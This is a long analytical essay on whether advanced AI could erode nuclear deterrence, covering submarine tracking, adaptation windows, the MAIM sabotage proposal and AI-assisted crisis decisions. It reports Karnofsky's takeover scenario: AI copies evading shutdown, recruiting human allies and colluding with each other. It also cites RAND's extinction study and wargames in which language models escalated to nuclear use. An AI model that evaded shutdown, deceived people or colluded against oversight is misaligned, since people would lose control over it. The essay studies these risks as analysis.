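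A government's response would also depend on the demand. It might give up a disputed island over a threat it only half believed, but if told to surrender, it might prefer to gamble that some of its weapons would survive, or to use them before it lost them. Geist worries that machines could be better at this kind of bargaining because they might be more ruthless, not more intelligent. He draws on Schelling's point that the more rational side does not always win. Someone who visibly throws away his hearing aid can no longer listen to threats, so the other side has to give way. A weaker state could use the same tactic by making its retaliation automatic.

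In June 1948, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain as a warning, but these aircraft could not carry atomic bombs. The blockade lasted almost a year, until an airlift had shown that the city could survive without road and rail supplies. The threat did not end the blockade, but it may have discouraged a wider war, since Soviet forces avoided shooting down the supply planes.

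## Could rivals adapt before the advantage is used?

A state that learns a rival can find its weapons will try to hide them better. Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the critical question is whether progress in AI becomes a usable military advantage faster than the threatened state can adapt. If it does, that state is vulnerable until it catches up.

Suppose the attacker needs b months to build a new capability. The defender notices d months after the work starts and then takes r months to respond. The length of the window is

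W = d + r − b

If W is negative, the defence is ready first. The times in the table are illustrative, but the three years for a submarine-tracking system and the six years for a new submarine fall within Pimpale's estimated ranges.

| New capability | Defender's response | b | d | r | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellites and drones that track submarines | A new kind of submarine | 36 | 6 | 72 | 42 months |
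| Satellites and drones that track submarines | Decoys and different patrols | 36 | 6 | 12 | None, ready 18 months early |
| Better analysis of existing images | New hiding places for launchers | 1 | 12 | 1 | 12 months |

People who disagree about submarines often have the same attack in mind but assume different responses. Pimpale emphasises the years it takes to build a new submarine, while sceptics emphasise decoys and changes in how crews operate. In the last row, the defender can respond quickly, and the window exists only because they are slow to notice the threat.

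### What rivals would notice

Rivals would see a country filling the sea with sensors or launching thousands of interceptors. But Winter-Levy says there might be no outward sign if AI got much better at interpreting the images and signals a country already collects.

Governments have kept major advances secret before. GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, discovered public-key cryptography, which now protects much internet traffic, years before anyone published it. In *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper based partly on interviews with senior national security figures, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) ask whether AI could make important discoveries inside a data centre with almost nothing for outsiders to observe. Military research used to need so many people and so much money that rivals usually had some idea of it.

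Secrecy is most useful for software. A hidden improvement in image analysis could threaten mobile launchers, and hidden malware could threaten command networks. But software alone cannot put an interceptor within reach of a missile or a microphone near a submarine. The attacker also may not notice when the defender adapts. If launcher crews change their routine for some unrelated reason, an attacker relying on last month's pattern could miss them. A defender that already varies its routines at random could evade the attacker in the same way without first noticing the threat.

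### The case that defenders would be too slow

*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that a nuclear deterrent mainly gives a state time, which is useful only if the state has advanced AI of its own. Such a state could use the time to strengthen its forces, which would keep the attacker uncertain and gain it more time, until the pace of invention slowed. According to the essay, China could probably do this. Russia has far more warheads than China but almost no ability to compete in AI, so its forces and economy would become obsolete unless China or another country supplied it with AI models and computers. The smaller nuclear powers would be even easier to disarm. These are one writer's judgements, not backed by a formal model, but they explain why the state with the most warheads might not be the safest.

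Pimpale reaches a similar conclusion by comparing costs. A threatened state can build more silos, but if its rival's AI has made missiles and interceptors cheap enough, each silo could cost more than the weapons that neutralise it. The threatened state would then fall further behind with every round of building.

Pruet and colleagues use a thought experiment to show how badly existing plans might fit a world with faster research. If AI made the science of undersea detection advance ten times as fast from 2030, by 2040 the field would reach the level otherwise expected in 2130. That is about fifty years after the last of America's planned Columbia-class submarines is due to retire. In 2040, that submarine would not yet have made its first patrol. Better sensors would still have to be built and deployed, and a defender with similar AI could also speed up research into hiding submarines. But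 a navy that orders ships for forty years of service would have trouble adjusting to even a small part of this change.

### The case that defenders could keep up

Winter-Levy gives two main reasons to expect defenders to adapt: many countermeasures are simple, so defenders can protect their weapons without the best technology, and the survival of their nuclear forces is likely to be among their highest priorities. He admits that adaptation is not guaranteed. The Soviet Union, for example, was slow to respond to American submarine tracking.

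The attacker's own institutions would also slow it down. A government has to test a new system, train people to use it and rewrite its war plans, all without provoking the enemy into striking first. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's effect on the military depends mostly on how well the military absorbs it.

A rival might also get some warning from AI research. Oscar Delaney, a researcher at IAPS, thinks an intelligence explosion would probably last months to years, long enough for a rival with good spies to notice. A faster one might take the rival by surprise, while in a slow one the leader might never get far enough ahead to dominate anyone. A few months' warning would be enough to send launchers out of their garrisons but not to build a submarine.

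A fast takeoff would shorten some parts of an attack more than others. Even if AI became superhuman within weeks, the attacker would still need time to build and launch satellites, but it could have better image analysis, new malware and a better plan for using its existing weapons almost immediately. The states most at risk would therefore be those that keep their launchers at known locations and rely on poorly protected networks. A state with several submarines already at sea would have more time to adapt.

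### How large are the leads?

People debating superintelligence often confuse being first with being far ahead. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) imagine AI progress as a series of numbered levels. An AI at level 30 might let its owner dominate a rival at level 15, but might not help much against one at level 29.

They give several reasons why leads tend to shrink. Copying an advance is usually easier than making it. A competitor can train its own model on a better model's answers (distillation), or a government can steal the model itself. They rate the leading AI companies' security at two or three on a scale where level five means a company could resist a top-priority operation by a powerful state.

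The public evidence suggests that leads are fairly short. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind closed ones, close to the British NCSC's estimate. How much that lead matters depends on how fast AI is improving. If the amount of useful research AI can do doubles every four months, a leader four months ahead can do twice as much as its rival. If it doubles every week, the same lead is about 17 doublings, and the leader can do roughly 130,000 times as much.

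AI developers had not reported progress close to the second pace. Anthropic, which is well placed to use AI to speed up its own work, found no sustained doubling of its research speed as of September 2026. That is evidence against a fast takeoff already being underway, but not against a later one. A feedback loop can be weak while people still do much of the work, then strengthen as AI takes over the rest.

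The gap between open and closed models is also an imperfect guide to the gap between governments. Companies may have better models than they release. A country that steals the best model may have too few chips to make full use of it, as Delaney notes about China. With a tenth of the computing power, it could run only a tenth as many copies at the same speed.

A lead in models is an even less reliable guide to a lead in weapons. Suppose two countries reach the same level of AI four months apart, and turning it into a submarine-tracking system takes three years. The leader gets its system four months before its rival could have one. But if the rival can prepare decoys and new patrol routes within a year of reaching that level, it finishes 20 months before the leader does. The lead in models would be decisive only if the leader's AI greatly shortened those three years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum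 cite Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe's argument that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, which a better model doesn't provide by itself.

### What a threatened state could do

The times in this table are rough, and a state could take several of these measures together.

| Response | Time needed | Benefit | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
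| Build more weapons | Years | More targets for the attacker | Expensive, and may provoke an arms race |
| Disperse forces and use decoys | Hours to months | More places to search | Worn-out crews and more accidents |
| Raise the alert level | Hours | Missiles can leave before they are hit | A false alarm could start a war |
| Let more people order a launch | Days to months | Retaliation survives the loss of leaders | Someone may launch by mistake |
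| Negotiate a treaty | Usually years | Limits on sensors, interceptors or computing | The leader may refuse or cheat |
| Sabotage the rival's AI | Hours to years | Delays the threat | May provoke retaliation |

The quick measures tend to be the most dangerous. During the 1960s the United States kept some nuclear-armed bombers in the air at all times so that a surprise attack could not catch all of them on the ground. Crashes in Spain in 1966 and Greenland in 1968 scattered radioactive material, and the flights ended. In 1983 a Soviet warning system reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the system had malfunctioned. He might not have had the chance if Soviet forces had been on higher alert or if a machine had been making the judgement.

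*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* argues that a state's willingness to take such risks depends mainly on its confidence in its second strike. A state that trusts its submarines to survive an attack can keep people in charge and wait for better information, while one that fears losing everything in the first ten minutes may hand more of the decision to machines. So a rumour that AI can find submarines could make nuclear forces more dangerous even if the rumour were false.

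Treaties are safer but harder to obtain. Pimpale suggests limits on satellite constellations, missile interceptors or the computing power used for military research. He doubts that the leading country would agree, because it would give up an advantage for little in return. The history of missile defence supports him. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their defences by treaty in 1972, when both were developing them. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002, when it was far richer than Russia. Smaller agreements are easier because they serve both sides. In November 2024, for example, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons, but that promise does not make submarines harder to find.

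### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose that states deter a bid for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage it, an approach they call "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after mutual assured destruction. If the United States raced to build superintelligence, China might corrupt the training of the model. If that failed, it could damage a data centre's power supply, and eventually it might fire missiles at the data centre. Fear of this response would stop either side from racing. They believe this situation is already emerging and that governments should try to make it more stable.

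Delaney thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If China did expect this, he puts the chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage at 60 per cent. If that happened, he thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25 per cent chance that all three would happen.

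The proposal depends heavily on China believing in the threat. If the first figure were 30 per cent, the result would fall to 11 per cent. Delaney doubts the first claim mainly on the grounds that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome nuclear deterrence. A government that trusted its submarines to deter an attack would have less reason to attack a data centre. It might still do so for fear that the AI would escape human control, since an uncontrolled superintelligence could threaten every country, whether or not that country's missiles still worked.

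RAND researchers have been among the strongest critics of this proposal, starting with *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025). In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that the threat isn't credible, because neither country could destroy hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without using nuclear weapons. No obvious threshold separates ordinary progress from a bid for dominance, so each side would have to watch the other constantly and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. A state that reached superintelligence before the attack came might also be able to block it. Mazarr adds that the comparison with mutual assured destruction is backwards, because the Cold War stayed cold when neither side could gain from striking first, while this proposal depends on both sides being ready to strike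 first.

Delaney answers some of these points. He thinks AI computing is concentrated enough to be fairly easy to damage, and so directly disagrees with Mazarr about how many targets matter. A threat can also work without a precise threshold. Russia doesn't know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, and that uncertainty restrains it. China could begin with minor sabotage, which would show how seriously it took the matter and leave time to negotiate.

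States have attacked dangerous programmes before. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981, but Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. American officials considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964 but decided against it. These cases suggest that covert sabotage of a nuclear power's AI is much more likely than an open attack. But sabotage may gain only a few months, and a country that expected it could move its computers underground or spread them over many sites.

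Timing makes the proposal even harder. Pimpale points out that sabotage has to come early, because once the lead is large, the rival has already trained the AI that matters. But the evidence that the lead will ever threaten a deterrent is weakest early on.

Mazarr proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while monitoring each other closely, avoiding falling far behind, and making their computers and essential services harder to disable. He accepts that the promises would mean little without trust. He also assumes that superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly, and concedes that a single sharp threshold could change both sides' calculations. His approach might therefore be too slow for a fast takeoff, and MAIM might be too dangerous.

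### When belief is enough

A state that is falling behind has to decide on the basis of what it expects. Let p be the chance, in its own estimate, that its rival will disarm or dominate it, L the loss if that happens, s the chance that an attack on the rival's AI would prevent it, and C the cost of attacking. Attacking looks worthwhile if

s × p × L > C

If L is 100, C is 30 and s is 50 per cent, the state attacks once it believes p is above 60 per cent. The formula uses the state's estimate of p, so a government that overestimates it could start a war over an advantage that would never have come. In a two-country model by Pruet and colleagues, the weaker side loses more by attacking than by waiting if the benefits of AI arrive gradually. If they arrive abruptly, it has a much stronger reason to strike. It is less likely to strike if it believes it still has time to respond.

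Beliefs about which country has the stronger AI are easy to get wrong because nobody can count AI capability the way analysts count missile silos in satellite images. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warn that two governments could reach opposite conclusions about who was stronger and go to war with both expecting to win. For example, one might have been hacked without knowing it. Rendall et al. add that fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis even if the fear was unjustified.

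In 1914 some German generals wanted to fight Russia before it finished a rearmament programme due to end in 1917, though historians disagree about how much this contributed to the First World War. In the late 1950s many American officials wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was about to take a big lead in long-range missiles. This led to an arms build-up but not to war. The United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles, even after learning that the Soviet lead did not exist.

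Neither government seems to see AI in these terms yet. Mazarr writes that American officials assume they are ahead and can stay ahead, while most reports suggest that Chinese experts expect a gradual contest in which putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model. Public statements could change that. Rendall and colleagues note that in 2024 a US congressional commission recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for artificial general intelligence, and Lalwani advises governments to be careful about describing AI as a wonder weapon, since their rivals may believe them.

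## Could it prevail without disarming anyone?

A nuclear deterrent protects a state from invasion and destruction, but does much less to stop it from becoming poor, isolated or dependent on someone else's technology. A country with a superintelligence might therefore get most of what it wanted while its rivals kept all their missiles. An AI acting for itself might own nothing that the missiles could usefully threaten. AI much weaker than a superintelligence could also help start a nuclear war that nobody wanted.

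### Dominance below the nuclear threshold

Hendrycks and colleagues describe a "subnuclear dominance" that would leave a rival's deterrent intact. This dominance would be partly economic. If enough capable AI agents could do the work of a skilled workforce, a country's power would depend less on its population and more on how many advanced chips it had.

History gives this idea some support. In their paper for OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues point out that general-purpose inventions have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have. Inventors developed the marine chronometer for merchant ships, but it also let European navies work out their longitude and reach countries that had been safe from them. Pat Fitch, a deputy director at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory, told Pruet and colleagues that whoever quietly used AI to develop fusion power or a $500 electric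 car could "own the economy of the world".

Nuclear threats are a poor defense against that kind of success, since no government would start a nuclear war over cheap cars. But small losses can add up. A country that lost a tenth of its remaining influence in each of ten disputes, none of them worth a war, would keep about a third of the influence it started with.

A better planner could cause such losses deliberately. Pruet and colleagues describe "traps", moves that look attractive at first but turn out badly several decisions later. For example, a trade agreement might leave a country dependent on its rival after six further decisions. A government that could reliably see only four decisions ahead would sign it, while one that could see seven ahead would refuse. An AI might therefore gain a sudden advantage once it could see far enough ahead to spot a typical trap, even if it saw only slightly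 further than its opponent. Traps work best where the rules are fixed, as in chess. In international politics, governments fall, prices change and allies quarrel, which limits how far ahead anyone can plan, and a country that discovers the trap can withdraw from the agreement.

Cyber power is harder to classify. Hendrycks and colleagues count an attack on critical infrastructure as subnuclear, but a winter without electricity could kill a great many people and threaten a government's survival, which is when nuclear threats are most credible. The 2018 US *Nuclear Posture Review* also listed attacks on civilian infrastructure among those that might bring a nuclear response. The victim's reaction would determine whether a cyberattack stayed below the nuclear threshold, so an attacker would probably have to use cyberweapons sparingly.

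The people Pruet and colleagues interviewed, mostly former officials and heads of national laboratories, were more cautious than either camp, and none was confident that they could predict AI's effects. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's AI centre, said that decision-makers hear both that AI will end the human race and that it "can't add 4 digit numbers". Many interviewees agreed with Richard Danzig, a former navy secretary, that how well institutions absorb the technology matters most. OpenAI has an interest in this view because it sells AI to governments, but the interviewees had long experience of trying to change such institutions.

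### North Korea, Vietnam and Afghanistan

The American economy is roughly a thousand times the size of North Korea's. For more than three decades, American governments have tried to end North Korea's nuclear programme with sanctions, threats, aid and summit meetings. They also reportedly tried to sabotage it with malware similar to Stuxnet, but could not reach the isolated machines. North Korea tested its first nuclear device in 2006 and five more by 2017.

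Nuclear weapons only partly explain how North Korea has resisted American pressure. It also has Chinese support and a great deal of artillery within range of greater Seoul. In 1994, 12 years before North Korea's first nuclear test, the Clinton administration considered bombing the country's main nuclear site but held back, in large part because it feared a terrible conventional war. Still, a poor state with frightening ways to retaliate has refused a superpower's main demand for a generation. A superintelligence would have to find some form of pressure that worked better than near-total economic isolation.

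North Korea's success is also very limited. Its weapons have kept its government in power but have not made the country rich or let it take over the South. If subnuclear dominance left Russia and China in a similar position, protected by their missiles while another country set the terms of trade and technology everywhere else, many people would say that the other country had won. A nuclear power can also collapse. The Soviet Union had tens of thousands of nuclear warheads when it broke up in 1991, but they were no help against a failing economy and republics that wanted to leave. Most of the causes were internal, though, so the Soviet case is better evidence that a nuclear power can collapse without a war than that a rival can cause the collapse.

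Technical superiority has also failed against opponents with no nuclear weapons. The United States dropped more bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia than all the Allies dropped in the Second World War. It withdrew its troops in 1973, and North Vietnam conquered the South two years later. In 2001, the United States and its Afghan allies drove the Taliban from power in about two months. American forces won nearly every large battle over the next 20 years against an enemy without an air force, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021.

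In both wars the Americans could destroy almost anything they could find, but they couldn't build a local government that enough people would fight for. They also cared less about the result than their enemies did, and could go home. Better information or greater reasoning ability might have helped with part of this. American officers in Afghanistan often didn't speak the local languages or know which official was stealing the police payroll, and an AI could have translated for them and identified the thief. Given how well AI already does in written persuasion, it might also have made a better case to villagers, though it is less clear that it could have made a corrupt government honest.

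Proponents of the overwhelming-power view could reply that a state willing to watch everyone all the time might not need consent. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that AI surveillance could sustain an "unshakable totalitarian regime". Such surveillance would be easiest to impose at home or on a country that had already surrendered, and much harder to impose on a nuclear power that still controlled its borders and telephone networks.

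### An AI with no cities to lose

Holden Karnofsky published his argument about human-level AI in 2022 on his blog, Cold Takes. He sets aside the question of why AI systems might turn on humanity and asks only whether they could win. His answer depends on the fact that developing an AI takes far more computing than running it. If training takes C operations, and one copy needs c operations a second, the same amount of computing could run this many copies for a year:

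N = C/(c × 31.5 million)

The last number is the number of seconds in a year. Karnofsky takes his values for C (10³⁰) and c (10¹⁴) from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, and they give about 320 million copies. That is more than 100 times the size of the American armed forces, including reserves, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

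The estimates are rough. If each copy needed ten times as much computing, there would be 32 million copies. This matters less than it seems, because hundreds of millions of copies doing office work would soon be waiting for laboratories and factories, as the bottleneck formula predicts. Far fewer might be enough if people had already put AI in charge of robots, weapons and company networks. Karnofsky expects people to do this because it would be profitable.

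People could try to switch the computers off. Karnofsky thinks this would hinder the AIs but not stop them, since they could win over human allies and keep some copies running on property that people officially owned. He doubts rival companies' AIs would restrain one another, because his scenario assumes they would cooperate. That assumption is the weakest step in the argument, because fifty governments and companies would have trained their systems for different purposes, and a single system that reported the plot could ruin it. He compares the warning signs to those before a revolution, when people can go from grumbling to fighting very quickly once they think they can win.

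Nuclear retaliation would work poorly against such an opponent, because there would be no enemy country to aim at. Copies of an AI might be running in data centres in a dozen countries, including the one under attack, so the government might have to bomb its own cities or those of a neutral country. If half of the copies were destroyed, the rest could replace them. The government would also have to know that it was under attack and by whom. Karnofsky adds that AIs could build up enough destructive power to make people hesitate, as many small countries have done.

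The bounded view's best reply is that an AI has a lot to lose, even if it has no cities. It needs electricity, cooling, spare parts and people to install them. If one server in five failed each year and nobody replaced it, only about a tenth would still work after ten years. The supply chain for new servers runs through a handful of advanced chip factories, and a single Dutch company supplies the machines that print the most advanced chips. Nuclear war would wreck much of this, so an AI that wanted to keep running would have good reason to avoid one. People could also threaten its power supply without using nuclear weapons.

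This dependence would protect people only while it lasted. An AI could cooperate until robots were able to maintain the power stations and chip factories. It could also take control but leave people in their jobs and rely on them for maintenance. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports that the International AI Safety Report found current systems incapable of causing a loss of human control. They would need to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding what they did and resisting shutdown. Axios also mentions recent cases of AI agents acting maliciously on their own, so some of these abilities were already appearing in a crude form.

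### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND studied whether AI could kill everyone. The scientist, Michael Vermeer, explains their method in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American). They hypothesized that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove this by working out three scenarios in detail. They did not estimate probabilities or ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone. *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (The Sociable, 2025) quotes their conclusions.

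| Scenario | Conclusion | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | No plausible way to cause extinction | Too few warheads to reach everyone or ruin all farmland |
| Engineered pandemic | Possible; the team could not rule it out | Isolated communities would survive unless something hunted them down |
| Deliberate heating of the planet | A true extinction threat | Hiding a huge chemical industry; the role of AI is unclear |

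In every scenario the AI would need four things: the aim of causing extinction, control of important physical systems, the ability to persuade or deceive people, and the ability to keep running without human maintainers. The last would be especially hard in a pandemic, because the power stations and data centres would almost certainly shut down as their workers died. Vermeer thinks someone could plausibly create an AI with all four, perhaps by accident. He still opposes shutting down AI development, because people value its benefits.

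*Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, a reply on LessWrong, objects that the study leaves out much of what worries AI researchers. An AI might manipulate people's beliefs so thoroughly that they never resisted, or steal money and hire people to do whatever it needed. RAND counted persuasion among its four requirements, so the omission is smaller than the reply suggests. But the team examined only familiar kinds of catastrophe, and a superintelligence might find others. Such scenarios are speculative and hard to settle by calculation, as the reply acknowledges.

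RAND's study found that human extinction would be very hard to cause, but this is only weak evidence that a takeover would be hard, because AIs could defeat humanity without killing everyone. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 survivors, so humanity would have survived by RAND's standard, though it would not have won. Karnofsky counts it as a defeat if AIs kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone, and containment might require far less destruction than extinction.

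### Misleading and hurrying leaders

Nuclear deterrence could also fail without anyone prevailing. In *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, published in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, Slovic and Lin (2026) argue that existing AI could contribute to a nuclear war even if nobody meant any harm. It could reinforce leaders' blind spots, overwhelm them with information during a crisis, and speed up escalation. Slovic, a psychologist, is known for his work on "psychic numbing", people's tendency to feel less about each death as the number of deaths rises. A briefing that reduced cities to casualty estimates in a table of options could encourage this numbing, whether a person or a machine wrote it.

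AI can influence a president without being part of the launch system. Scharre and Depp (2026) say in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that the Pentagon gives low priority to using AI in nuclear operations and is concentrating on planning, intelligence analysis and office work. The Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence and planning in operations against Iran. In a crisis with a nuclear power, the same tools could affect what the president saw and which responses his staff suggested.

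An experiment at King's College London gives some idea of what those suggestions might be like. Kenneth Payne had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95 per cent of the games, according to Zimo's *Britanska studija pokazuje da umjetna inteligencija bira nuklearnu eskalaciju*. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* opens by giving this figure as the rate of nuclear strikes, but its later account shows that it refers to signalling. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 86 per cent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 per cent. There were only three all-out attacks, one deliberate and two accidental.

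No model surrendered or made a real concession. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in games without a time limit but escalated sharply when it faced a deadline. The games had no real victims, and newer models may behave differently. But real nuclear crises also have deadlines, and an adviser that becomes more aggressive as time runs out would be a bad one to rely on.

False information is another danger. RAND's nuclear scenario included AI feeding leaders propaganda about an enemy's intentions and falsifying technical data. Dnes.bg's *Как фалшивите видеоклипове могат да доведат до края на света?* reports an essay in which Erin Dumbacher cites a false broadcast from 2023 that led some people to believe Vladimir Putin had announced a full mobilisation. Officials can usually expose such a fake with a few telephone calls, but they might not have time if it arrived with an ambiguous radar warning.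 An American president can order a nuclear strike without anyone else's agreement.

On ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, Pranay Vaddi, a former White House arms control official, discussed whether better data would reduce nuclear risk or just make escalation faster and harder to follow. Better data could increase the risk if it led leaders to trust warning systems too much. Suppose that on each day of a crisis there is a one in 10,000 chance of a real attack, which the warning system always detects, and a one in 1,000 chance of a false alarm. Only about 9 per cent of alarms are then real. If AI cut false alarms tenfold, about half of alarms would be real. But if leaders then acted on one false alarm in five instead of one in 100, the daily risk of a mistaken launch would double.

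Dumbacher wants people to keep control of early warning as well as the decision to launch. Petrov, the Soviet officer who dismissed the false alarm of 1983, doubted it partly because the warning system was new and showed only five missiles. An officer whose AI had been right for years would have less reason to doubt a false alarm.
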